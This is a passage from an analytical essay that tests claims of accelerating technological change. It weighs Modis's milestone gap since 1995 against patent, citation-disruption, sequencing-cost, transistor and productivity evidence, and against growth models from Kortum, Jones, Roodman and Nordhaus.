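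The 1995 milestone, which combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome, sets an easier standard to meet. Sequencing had changed little in medicine when Modis listed it. Smartphones, gene editing, cheap solar power and mRNA vaccines are arguably comparable when taken together. The best reason to reject this group is that smartphones, its strongest member, extended the internet, so including them might count the same revolution twice.

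Social media is another possible milestone in the gap. The last milestone on Modis's revised list is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", dated to 2023. But Facebook passed a billion users in 2012, the same year he doubted its importance. Under his rule of dating milestones by their impact, social media belongs in the early 2010s, so by grouping it with AI he moved it out of the gap.

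### What one more milestone would change

The four candidates date, on average, to about 2013. Suppose Modis had accepted such a bundle as a milestone and dated it to 2012, the year he first argued from missing milestones. The interval after the internet would have been 17 years. His exponential had predicted about 14 years and his logistic 38, so the exponential would have been off by three years and the logistic by 21. The amount of change he calculates for the internet would have been 1/17, or 0.059 units, more than twice the peak of his bell curve. By the end of 2021, two of the milestones predicted by the exponential would have been missing instead of five.

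The same milestone also changes the odds. The table uses the earlier method for a milestone that ends a gap, but adds the empty years from 2012 to 2021. In the last row, the rate depends on the latest milestone, so it roughly doubles after 2012.

| Pattern compared with a steady rate | Odds with no milestone | Odds with one in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 50 years | 1.1 to 1 for steady | 1.1 to 1 for exponential |
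| Exponential, doubling every 10 years | 2.7 to 1 for steady | 1.2 to 1 for exponential |
| Korotayev's hyperbola, rate added up | 11 to 1 for steady | 2 to 1 for steady |
| Modis's exponential, rate set by the latest milestone | 4 to 1 for steady | 2.3 to 1 for steady |

The hyperbolic patterns remain slightly less likely than a steady rate, because they predict at least one more milestone between 2012 and 2021. But no row in the last column contains strong evidence. If we also accept Modis's date of 2023 for AI, the intervals since 1900 are 50, 45, 17 and 11 years with the 2012 bundle, and 50, 45 and 28 years without it.

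## What many small advances can mean

Even if nobody has overlooked a milestone since 1995, the gap has several possible explanations, with different implications for growth. An existing technology may have matured before its successor was ready. Small advances may have compounded steadily enough to sustain growth without a milestone. First-rate results may be so rare that even a fast-growing research effort produces only a few per century. Inventors may also have been recombining what they already had, which leads to a singularity in some models and a slowdown in others.

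### One S-curve ends before the next begins

When a technology nears the top of its S-curve and no successor is ready, only small advances remain and growth stalls until the next curve begins. *Big and Small* (2010) describes this pattern in astronomy, where Martin Harwit found that most important discoveries came from new instruments, usually within five years of the new capability. A decade without major discoveries in such a field may only mean that nobody has built a new instrument.

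The historian of science Derek de Solla Price thought that when a field's exponential growth reaches a ceiling, a change of technology may start it again. *Big and Small* concludes, with admitted simplification, that fields which stopped growing have died out, so all the active ones are still growing exponentially. If so, a survey of active fields makes new technologies seem to restart growth more reliably than they do.

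Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether such a series can continue indefinitely. *Making AI Inevitable* describes Kurzweil's version as a cascade in which each curve is steeper than the one before. Modis replies that the small curves lie within a larger S-curve, the envelope, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the Italian railways, built in three waves. Both had an obvious ceiling, because there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so many railways. The examples show that a series of S-curves can saturate, but not that technology as a whole is close to doing so.

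Modis also proposes a way to estimate how far an envelope has progressed. In his construction, the small curves last longest in the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards both ends. If a worker loading boxes at a computer factory notices that product names change three times as often as before, then by this method the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil would interpret the same observation as acceleration.

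Modis applied the rule to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its replacement, later versions had shorter lives, and he expected the process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then lasted just over six years, about a year longer than XP. The rule also conflicts with his milestones. He writes that each small curve follows a fundamental change, such as a major innovation. If his canonical milestones are these changes, the drop in intervals from 316 years to 45 would put the envelope at at least about 97 percent of its ceiling. But his milestone fit puts it near the halfway point, where intervals should be longest under the rule.

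*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* combines the two positions in one equation. If y is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far and k is a constant, then

y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

While y is small, this is almost ky², which gives hyperbolic growth. As y approaches 1, growth falls toward zero. The percentage growth rate peaks when y is one-third, but the absolute amount added per year peaks at one-half. Between those two points, the percentage growth rate would be falling while the amount added each year was still rising.

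A new method can restart growth after a fitted curve has passed its peak. Modis's examples include cumulative US oil production, which closely followed a logistic curve. Annual output peaked in 1970 and had fallen to 5 million barrels a day by 2008, consistent with such a curve. Hydraulic fracturing then opened up shale deposits, and by 2019 output was above 12 million barrels a day, well over the 1970 peak. For almost four decades, no one could have told from the production figures whether the decline was permanent.

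Saturation shows up as a yearly percentage improvement that keeps falling even though research spending does not. To decide between Kurzweil and Modis, researchers would have to compare successive technologies. If each new technology adds fewer doublings than the last, the envelope of their growth curves is levelling off.

### Small advances that compound

A quantity that improves by 3 percent a month grows by 43 percent a year and more than a millionfold in 40 years, although people would not call any single month's improvement a breakthrough.

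Transistor counts have grown at almost that pace. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025 has 184 billion. The count doubled 26 times in 54 years, growing 40 percent a year. Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 graphics processor, has 336 billion. Most of the growth came from making transistors smaller. Between the 4004 and Intel's Poulson chip of 2012, the number of transistors per square millimetre rose 30,000-fold, while chip area rose 45-fold.

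Modis cited Poulson as evidence that the trend was bending into an S-curve. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law of regular doubling is named, expected three more generations of chips. Modis reasoned that a gradual slowdown would make the total increase less than eightfold. He drew a curve that levelled off by the late 2020s, but he imposed that date on the fit rather than deriving it from the data. Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to end before 2020.

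Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, so eight times as many would be about 25 billion. The M3 Ultra, which is two pieces of silicon joined together, has 59 times as many as Poulson. Each piece alone has about 30 times as many.

Growth in the transistor count has slowed somewhat. The count doubled every 2.0 years from 1971 to 2012 and every 2.2 years from 2012 to 2025, or every 2.7 years if we count only the transistors on one piece of silicon. Joining two pieces, a new method, doubles the count in a single step. The choice of measure also matters. Processor clock speeds have risen only slowly since the mid-2000s, so someone tracking them would have concluded that growth was levelling off while the transistor count was still growing exponentially.

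The cost of sequencing a human genome shows a much larger jump. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) for 2001 and 2022. The blog post *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing* quotes the institute's figures for 2007 and 2011.

| Period | Cost per genome | Cost halved about every |
|---|---|---|
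| September 2001 to July 2007 | $95 million to $8.9 million | 20 months |
| July 2007 to July 2011 | $8.9 million to $10,500 | 5 months |
| July 2011 to May 2022 | $10,500 to about $500 | 30 months |

More than half of the halvings in the cost per genome happened in the four years from 2007 to 2011. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the sequencing centres' figures switch in January 2008 from the older Sanger method to second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments in parallel. Short fragments are harder to assemble, so the institute assumes that the most common new machines must read each part of the genome 30 times instead of six. The cost still fell sharply. Part of the drop reflects an easier task, because the later figures assume that a finished human genome is available as a guide.

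Ultima Genomics (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, advertised the latest figure, a $60 genome, in October 2026. This is a manufacturer's headline price, so it is not comparable with NHGRI's figures, which include labour, overheads and the cost of the machines spread over three years.

The new sequencing method cut costs about 800-fold in four years, but it is not a milestone on Modis's list, which already includes the sequencing of the human genome in its 1995 cluster. One S-curve can therefore replace another within a single milestone, and a gap between milestones can include some of the fastest improvement ever measured. This weakens the argument's second premise, that growth should bring milestones.

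However, both technologies are famous for how fast they improved, and most products also depend on things that improve slowly, so neither trend shows that technology as a whole was growing exponentially.

If small advances are compounding, the percentage improvement stays constant through the gap, whereas under saturation it shrinks. Researchers can distinguish compounding from a succession of S-curves by splitting the trend wherever the method changed. If improvement is steady within each method, small advances are enough to sustain growth. If it slows within each method and recovers only with the next, growth depends on new methods. DNA sequencing costs have fallen much more slowly since 2011, so sequencing looks more like the second case, while transistor counts look more like the first.

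### Why first-rate results may stay rare

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the returns to research depend on how good a result has to be. If the total number of results is proportional to effort, E, the number that reach a given standard is proportional to E^q. The exponent q is 1 for routine results and falls towards zero as the standard rises. A hundredfold increase in effort then yields 100 times as many routine results, but only ten times as many results of the standard for which q is one-half. Under Rescher's law, the number of first-rate results grows with the logarithm of effort, so they arrive at a steady rate even when effort grows exponentially.

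The mathematics of record-breaking offers a reason why such a law might hold. Suppose each research project is a random draw from the same distribution of quality, and a first-rate result is one that beats everything before it. Among the first n projects, each is equally likely to be the best, so the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

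This gives 2.9 records in the first 10 projects, 5.2 in the first 100 and 7.5 in the first 1,000. Every further tenfold increase in the number of projects adds 2.3 records, however their quality is distributed.

Suppose research effort and the total number of projects both grow by 4 percent a year. In a century the total rises 50-fold. Since ln 50 is 3.9, that century should have about four records, or one every 25 years. The next century should also have about four, even though it has 50 times as many projects.

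A period contains no record if the best of all projects up to its end came before the period began. The chance of this equals the share of those projects that came before the period. The total number of projects grows 2.8-fold in 26 years, so the chance of a 26-year gap with no record is 1/2.8, or 36 percent.

In this model, the time between records depends on how fast research effort is growing, not on how large it is. The last four intervals on Modis's list, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, would correspond to growth in effort of about 0.3, 0.8, 2.0 and 2.2 percent a year. A single interval gives a poor estimate of a growth rate, but research effort plausibly grew faster as countries industrialised. Once that growth rate became steady, the intervals would stop shrinking even if technology had no ceiling.

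Counting records does not show how much each one is worth. The economist Samuel Kortum worked out in 1997 what this kind of search implies for productivity. The answer depends on how common extremely good techniques are. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a technique is better than x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, so finding one twice as good takes 2ᵃ times as many attempts. After N attempts, the best technique is proportional to N^(1/a), which means that

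growth rate of productivity = growth rate of cumulative research / a

If a is 2 and research grows by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. Records arrive only about every 25 years, and each raises productivity by about 65 percent on average. Productivity can therefore grow exponentially without records ever becoming more frequent.

The result holds only if research effort keeps growing. If effort is constant and a equals 2, productivity grows by 0.5 percent a year after a century of searching and by 0.25 percent a year after two centuries. Growth slows even though many better techniques remain to be found.

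It also requires a distribution with a long enough tail. If very good techniques are much rarer than in a Pareto distribution, each new record may add only a fixed amount to productivity. Productivity then rises in a straight line, and its percentage growth declines, even though research grows exponentially. If there is a best possible technique, the gains shrink towards zero as the search approaches it.

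Some measures of progress rise in a straight line. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, notes that life expectancy did so for 170 years, and argues that the measurable results of science funding grow much more slowly than the resources invested. That linear rise fits the case where each record adds a fixed amount, but life expectancy is an imperfect test because it also depends on income, diet and sanitation.

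Kortum's model is a special case of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) notes that researchers have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. With productivity A, research effort R and a constant c, it is

A′/A = cRᵏ / Aᵇ

The exponent k measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and b measures how much harder each advance makes the next. In Kortum's model, k is 1 and b is a. When productivity and effort both grow at constant rates, productivity grows k/b times as fast as effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same kind of ratio, but suggests that it would not hold if self-improving machines push growth off its steady path.

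*Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) describes the pace of discovery as the result of both rising effort and rising difficulty. Scientists have found about four chemical elements and 250 mammal species per decade, while the number of known asteroids has grown almost exponentially. Greater effort roughly offset the rising difficulty for elements and far outpaced it for asteroids. These figures count all discoveries, not records, so they support the general idea of rising difficulty more than they support Rescher's law.

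Researchers could test whether first-rate results are merely rare or a field is saturated by looking at fields whose funding grew for decades and then levelled off. If the results are merely rare, they should become less frequent after funding levels off and recover when funding grows again. If the field is saturated, extra funding should make little difference.

### New technologies made from old ones

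The record model treats every project as a fresh draw, but inventors mostly build on what already exists. A stock of N inventions contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs leads to new inventions each year, then

N′ = μN²

where μ is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes 50 years, the second takes 25, the third 12.5, and the number of inventions becomes infinite after 100 years.

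The singularity can disappear if inventions go out of date. In the model of Solé and colleagues, the outcome depends on k, the number of earlier inventions that each new one combines, and on γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old inventions lose their usefulness. The total grows according to

N′ ∝ N^(k(1 − γ))

This produces a singularity only if the exponent is greater than 1, so k must be greater than 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.5, each invention must combine more than two earlier ones, and if γ is 0.8, it must combine more than five. If inventions become obsolete on a fixed time scale instead, no value of k is large enough.

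Another limit is the number of people available to try the combinations. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in 1998 that there are soon more possible combinations than anyone can develop. Growth then depends on the share of resources a society spends on research, and the rapid increase in possible combinations does not produce explosive growth in output.

The quality of the combinations also matters. In a 2023 paper, Jones combined recombination with Kortum's search. People can choose about a million combinations from 20 components and about a trillion from 40. If they evaluate all of them, growth can be exponential even when very good results are extremely rare, because the number of combinations rises so fast. The expected number of records also doubles, from about 14 with 20 components to 28 with 40. If the number of components grows exponentially, records would therefore come faster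 and faster, and a long gap would be evidence against this mechanism. If the number of attempts is limited, records could still arrive at a steady rate.

Solé and colleagues compared their equations with US patents from 1835 to 2010. The number of patents grew roughly exponentially during the industrial revolution and more slowly than that for most of the twentieth century. After 1980 growth looked hyperbolic, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2027. Patenting thus accelerated in the years when Modis found no milestones, after growing more slowly in the period that produced nuclear energy, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure. Inventors recombining existing technologies could explain both observations. Solé and colleagues cite an earlier patent study which found that new technological capabilities were appearing more slowly, while inventors kept finding new combinations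 of existing ones.

The hyperbolic trend did not last. On the fitted curve, the total number of US patents should have more than quadrupled between 2010 and 2024, but it grew by only a little over 50%. Solé and colleagues had warned that it was hard to decide which years to fit, and that changes at the patent office had affected the counts.

If recombination drives progress, the number of new inventions should rise with the stock of old ones even when the number of researchers stays the same. None of the other mechanisms predicts this. The age of the inventions being combined would then help show whether a singularity is possible. If inventors still draw on very old ones, inventions are losing their usefulness slowly enough for hyperbolic growth. If they use only recent ones, the stock of useful inventions has stopped growing.

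### The argument from low-hanging fruit

Some sceptics go further and argue that running out of easy discoveries is evidence against any future growth explosion. The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that many of the great improvements between 1870 and 1970 could happen only once. Signals already travel around the world at close to the speed of light. The efficiency of the best solar cells has risen more than 40-fold since the late nineteenth century, but physics allows at most about one more doubling. On this view, the high growth of the mid-twentieth century came from a cluster of such gains, and a similar cluster is now less likely.

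Those who think an explosion is possible reply that progress always looks like this. Two thousand years ago, a sceptic could have said that farming, cities and trade were the easy discoveries and that growth would never be faster, but growth later sped up because far more people were looking for new ideas. If easy discoveries run out whether or not an explosion is coming, then their running out is little evidence either way.

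The record model supports this reply. On average, the first ten projects set 2.9 records and the next 90 set only 2.3, so early success looks easy in retrospect even if the supply of better techniques is unlimited.

We also can't infer much about other technologies from a list of those near their limits. Heat pumps, for example, deliver about four units of heat per unit of electricity, while the physical limit for a ten-degree temperature difference is about 30. An entirely new technology may have even more room to improve.

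Sceptics have a better argument in the slowdown of economic growth. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent a year in the 2010s, after roughly doubling in size three times. Very rough estimates of earlier history show growth speeding up over every three doublings. Rising effort used to more than make up for the rising difficulty of making advances, but apparently it has not for the past half-century. Defenders generally accept this as evidence against an explosion. A shortage of easy discoveries may explain the slowdown, but treating it as a second piece of evidence would count the same fact twice.

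The strength of this evidence depends on why research effort stopped keeping up. In Kortum's model with a equal to 2, research has to quadruple each time productivity doubles to keep growth constant, and more than quadruple for growth to accelerate. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and some of them became inventors. That link weakened when birth rates fell in richer countries. A slowdown with this cause could end without new easy discoveries if higher output again paid for much more research, for example by machines.

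## What patents, papers and productivity show

Researchers have also looked for a slowdown without choosing a handful of milestones, by counting thousands of inventions, comparing the wording of millions of patents, tracing citations between scientific papers and tracking output per hour of work. Several of these measures show a decline, but most of it happened before 1995, and there is little sign that the absolute number of breakthroughs fell during Modis's gap.

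### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, argued that innovation has been declining since the nineteenth century. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873. He concluded that by 2004 technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit, beyond which further inventions are physically possible but not worth their cost. He expected it to reach 95 percent in 2038.

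The result depends on dividing by population. Huebner accepts that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but says that population grew faster. The curve fitted with his published constants gives about 21 events a year worldwide in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000, so the total peaks a century later than the rate per person. The total matters more for the argument from a gap, because a milestone changes the world however many people are alive when it arrives. The rate per person is better evidence on whether inventing has become harder, but world population is a crude measure even for that, since much of its growth was in poor countries with few inventors.

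Huebner addressed that problem by counting patents granted to US residents per head of the US population. The rate peaked in 1916. But Reason's *Creative Accounting* pointed out that it had halved by 1985 and then climbed back to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. By 2019 US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people, more than in any year Huebner studied. Changes in patent law and company habits may explain much of the rise, but they could equally explain the earlier fall.

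According to an account quoted in *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005), Modis agreed with Huebner that exponential change cannot last, but he expected a long, slow decline mirroring technology's climb instead of a plunge. Their dates for the peak are more than a century apart, so Huebner's data do not support Modis's curve well.

John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change, replied that people may be looking for innovation in the wrong place. He thinks machines do a growing share of the work of improvement, inside products where nobody would record it as an event. A review quoted in the MetaFilter post *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) adds that innovation started by humans may level off naturally as incomes rise and technology meets more of people's needs. Smart may be right, but confirming this kind of progress would require a measure other than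 lists of inventions.

### Breakthrough patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) compared the text of over nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They treat a patent as important if its wording differs from that of patents in the previous five years but resembles that of patents in the following ten. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor scores highly because it was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later appeared in tens of thousands of patents. A General Motors patent from 1990 gets little credit for using the same phrase because many earlier patents had used it.

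The top tenth of patents count as breakthroughs. They come in three waves relative to the US population: 1870 to 1880, 1920 to 1935, and 1985 to the end of the data. Computing, genetics and telecommunications dominate the third wave, which includes the first 15 years of Modis's gap. Poets&Quants (2019) contrasts this finding with Robert Gordon's view that recent changes have been "evolutionary and continuous". Kelly and colleagues agree with Gordon that productivity growth has slowed, but consider the current wave comparable to the earlier booms.

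One test of the measure was how it ranked about 250 historically significant patents. On average, it placed them above 74 percent of all patents, compared with 54 percent when ranked by citations. It ranked some far too low, including pasteurisation and Morse code, which landed in the bottom fifth.

The adjustment for time is a bigger problem. Language changes, so Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average importance before picking out the breakthroughs. The subtraction would hide a general decline in the importance of patents. It also means the number of breakthroughs tends to rise with the number of patents. If twice as many patents are granted and their importance varies around the average as much as before, the number of breakthroughs doubles. Some of the third wave must therefore come from the patent boom after 1980. Kelly and colleagues also warn that a rush of similar patents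 in one field, such as software, can make each of them look influential.

The index is good evidence against the idea that the years after 1995 were empty. It's much weaker evidence that they matched the 1870s.

### Disruptive papers and patents

The best-known evidence for a slowdown in science is a 2023 article in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They used the CD index, which measures whether later researchers who cite a paper also go on citing the work it was built on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

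CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both the new paper and its references, and two cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced the work it cites, and a score of −1 means that every later paper counted cites both the paper and its references. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

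"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" (Nature, 2023) reports a decline in the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when later work cites a paper without also citing that paper's references. Across 25 million papers, the average index fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell similarly between 1980 and 2010.

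*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall to papers that appear in the database without any references. Since no later work can be recorded as citing such a paper's references, a single citation of the paper itself gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score from the original charts, but they still counted in the averages. Without them, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues looked up random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Record-keeping improved over time, so these false maximum scores became less common.

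Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that when they matched their critics' sample to another database, a fifth of the matched works were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, which really have no references. Park and colleagues then ran the critics' own statistical model, which allows for papers without references, on their original data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

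*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, and the two sides still disagree. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that correction removes almost the entire decline but doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. The published critique has a milder title than the 2024 version and says only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Funk told INSEAD, the business school where Park works, that the finding "holds every time".

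The two sides' results are closer than their statements suggest. A fall of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the original falls in the social and physical sciences, although the model adjusts for other changes in citation habits as well as for missing references. It is also hard to believe that the average physical-science paper of 1945 scored 0.36 if Nobel-winning papers score 0.131. Most of the original drop was probably an artefact, but a smaller decline probably remains.

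The correction for patents is even larger. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, found that the original analysis ignored citations to patents from before 1976. It treated one 1980 patent, which cites 13 patents from 1958 to 1974, as citing none. With the old citations included, the average disruption score falls from 0.09 to 0.05 instead of from 0.39 to 0.05, which removes 88 percent of the decline. They also found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially since 2008.

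*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) argues that the index also falls as the volume of research grows. Longer reference lists make later papers more likely to cite one of a given paper's references by chance, which raises B and R. According to The Economist, the paper's reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

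Other critics doubt that the index measures breakthroughs. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise this objection to a study that used the index to link ageing researchers to declining disruption. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (Newig et al., 2026) found that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or researchers in different subfields ignoring each other's work.

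The defenders' best argument is that other methods also show a decline. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, catalogue 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of these don't use citations. An analysis of patent texts found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, and studies of car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints also found declines. The catalogue is less independent than its length suggests, because Park, Leahey and Funk helped write it and about 20 of the studies share a single database. The decline in woodblock prints also means that the methods may be detecting something that happens to any maturing body of work, rather than something about technology. Young fields can become more disruptive. One study in the catalogue found that AI research did so after 2014, though another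 found that AI patents became less disruptive.

Even if the decline is real, it is a decline in average disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant while the total multiplied. Another study, of 41 million papers, found the same for 1965 to 2020, although the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 percent to under 20. These findings imply a steady supply of breakthroughs, as one would expect if first-rate results stay rare however much research people do.

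The timing of the fall doesn't match the gap either. The steepest fall came before 1990, a period in which Modis counts nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor as milestones. If a falling average meant that milestones had stopped, they should have stopped earlier.

### Nobel discoveries and the cost of ideas

For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked 93 physicists at leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and choose the more important one. In 1,370 comparisons, the physicists favoured discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, over those from most later decades. Similar surveys in chemistry and medicine found a slight improvement in the second half of the twentieth century. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important discoveries were arriving at a nearly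 constant rate, despite an enormous increase in the money and people devoted to science.

The Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes each year, so this method can only compare the importance of the winning discoveries, not count breakthroughs. But if great discoveries had become much more common, the committees would have had more to choose from, and the winners should have looked more impressive over time. One weakness is that physicists learn the discoveries of the 1920s as the foundations of their subject, while newer work has had less time to become foundational. The comparison also stops at the end of the 1980s, because too few later discoveries had won prizes, so it provides no evidence about the gap itself.

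In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the United States, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Macher and colleagues quote the economists' summary that it halves every 13 years. Keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

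Most of that 41-fold fall comes from a 23-fold rise in the number of researchers, since the growth rate fell by a factor of only about 1.8. The measure also rests on the assumption that a constant number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, in which case a falling percentage is normal. If productivity tripled over the period, the amount added per researcher fell by a factor of about 14 instead of 41. Either way, the same amount of progress came to require many more researchers.

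As in Kortum's model, growth can stay exponential as long as research keeps expanding, but hyperbolic growth would need research to expand ever faster.

### Growth in output per hour

Gordon and the economist Tyler Cowen are the leading advocates of the stagnation thesis. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon calculated that US output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that Americans had used up free land, the gains from educating clever but unschooled children, and the most rewarding technologies. Both date the slowdown to the early 1970s, a generation before Modis's gap begins.

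The table gives growth in US output per hour. Figures up to 2015 come from the economist Chad Syverson, and the last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

The gap includes one of the fastest periods of productivity growth and the slowest. Growth nearly doubled in the years just after Modis's last milestone, then fell by more than half. Since 2019 it has returned to slightly above its post-1947 average of 2.2 percent. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.4 percent, revised up from the first estimate of 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. One business cycle that began with a pandemic cannot show that stagnation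 is over, but the data no longer show a worsening slowdown.

The productivity slowdown after 2004 was probably real, although a common objection to the stagnation thesis is that the statistics miss free products such as online search and maps. Syverson found that for this to explain the slowdown, close to $3 trillion a year in US output would have to be uncounted, far more than most estimates of what those products are worth to their users.

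These figures are not evidence against exponential growth, because steady growth of about 2 percent a year is exponential. US output per person has grown at close to that pace since about 1870, through several of Modis's milestones and the gap after 1995. A logistic curve fits less well, because its percentage growth should keep falling, whereas productivity growth has recovered twice since 1995. However, the swings are large enough that they could hide a slow logistic decline.

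Steady growth is much harder to reconcile with a hyperbola that is close to its limit, because the percentage growth rate on a hyperbola is inversely proportional to the time left. If output per hour had been growing at 2 percent a year in 1995 on a curve with Korotayev's limit of 2029, growth should have risen to about 23 percent a year by 2026, as the time left fell from 34 years to three.

David Roodman's 2020 model of world output is a fairer test because it allows for random variation. From estimates going back twelve thousand years, he found that each doubling of output tends to raise the growth rate by about 46 percent. In his median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. On a smooth curve that matches these two results, the growth rate is 1.82 divided by the number of years left until 2047, which gives 6.5 percent in 2019. The actual rate was about 3 percent. The curve rises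 by 69 percent from 2019 to 2026, while the world economy grew by a little over 20 percent. If the curve starts from actual output in 2019, the world economy is now more than a quarter below it. The pandemic explains only a small part of the shortfall. Roodman himself did not treat the model as a literal forecast, and took its infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods.

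In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that if computers can easily replace other inputs, their falling price should lead firms to use more and more of them, until nearly all income goes to capital and growth takes off. From this he derived seven tests, including whether productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of capital made up of computers and software are rising. Most tests were negative. The two shares were rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

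Labour's share of US business output has since fallen further, to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is the lowest since its records began in 1947. Nordhaus's model predicts a falling share, but so do explanations unrelated to a singularity, such as greater market power for large companies. The test would become persuasive if the share kept falling while productivity growth kept rising.

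### Korotayev's turning point in 2018

Korotayev's hyperbola through Modis's milestones reaches its limit in 2029, but he also told IQ.HSE, his university's magazine, that "a singularity already occurred in 2018" and that the world is now slowing down. By "singularity" he again means the end of acceleration, not an explosion. He expects another wave of acceleration from about 2030, with its own turning point in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

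The later date comes from a theory of technological cycles. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022) divides the past 40,000 years into four eras, based on hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry, and information technology. Each era has six phases whose relative lengths stay about the same from era to era, and a hyperbola fits the pace of change from phase to phase almost perfectly. However, the researchers drew the boundaries between the phases themselves, which makes the close fit less impressive.

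Their theory does offer an explanation of the gap. It holds that periods of basic breakthroughs alternate with periods in which people improve and spread existing technology. The current period of improvement, on this account, began in the mid-1990s and should last until about 2030, so the theory predicts a run of small advances after 1995.

The evidence for a peak in 2018 is weak. Korotayev says in the interview that the number of truly important patents has declined since the 1950s and 1960s, but Kelly and colleagues found that breakthrough patents rose from the mid-1980s. US productivity has also grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before. But economic data can't rule out his later date. If growth followed a hyperbola ending in 2106, a rate of 2 percent in 1995 would have risen only to about 2.8 percent by 2026, a change small enough to be hidden by the fluctuations in the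 table.

### The delay between invention and productivity

Productivity figures are a poor guide to what inventors achieved in the same years, because a new technology can take decades to affect productivity. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

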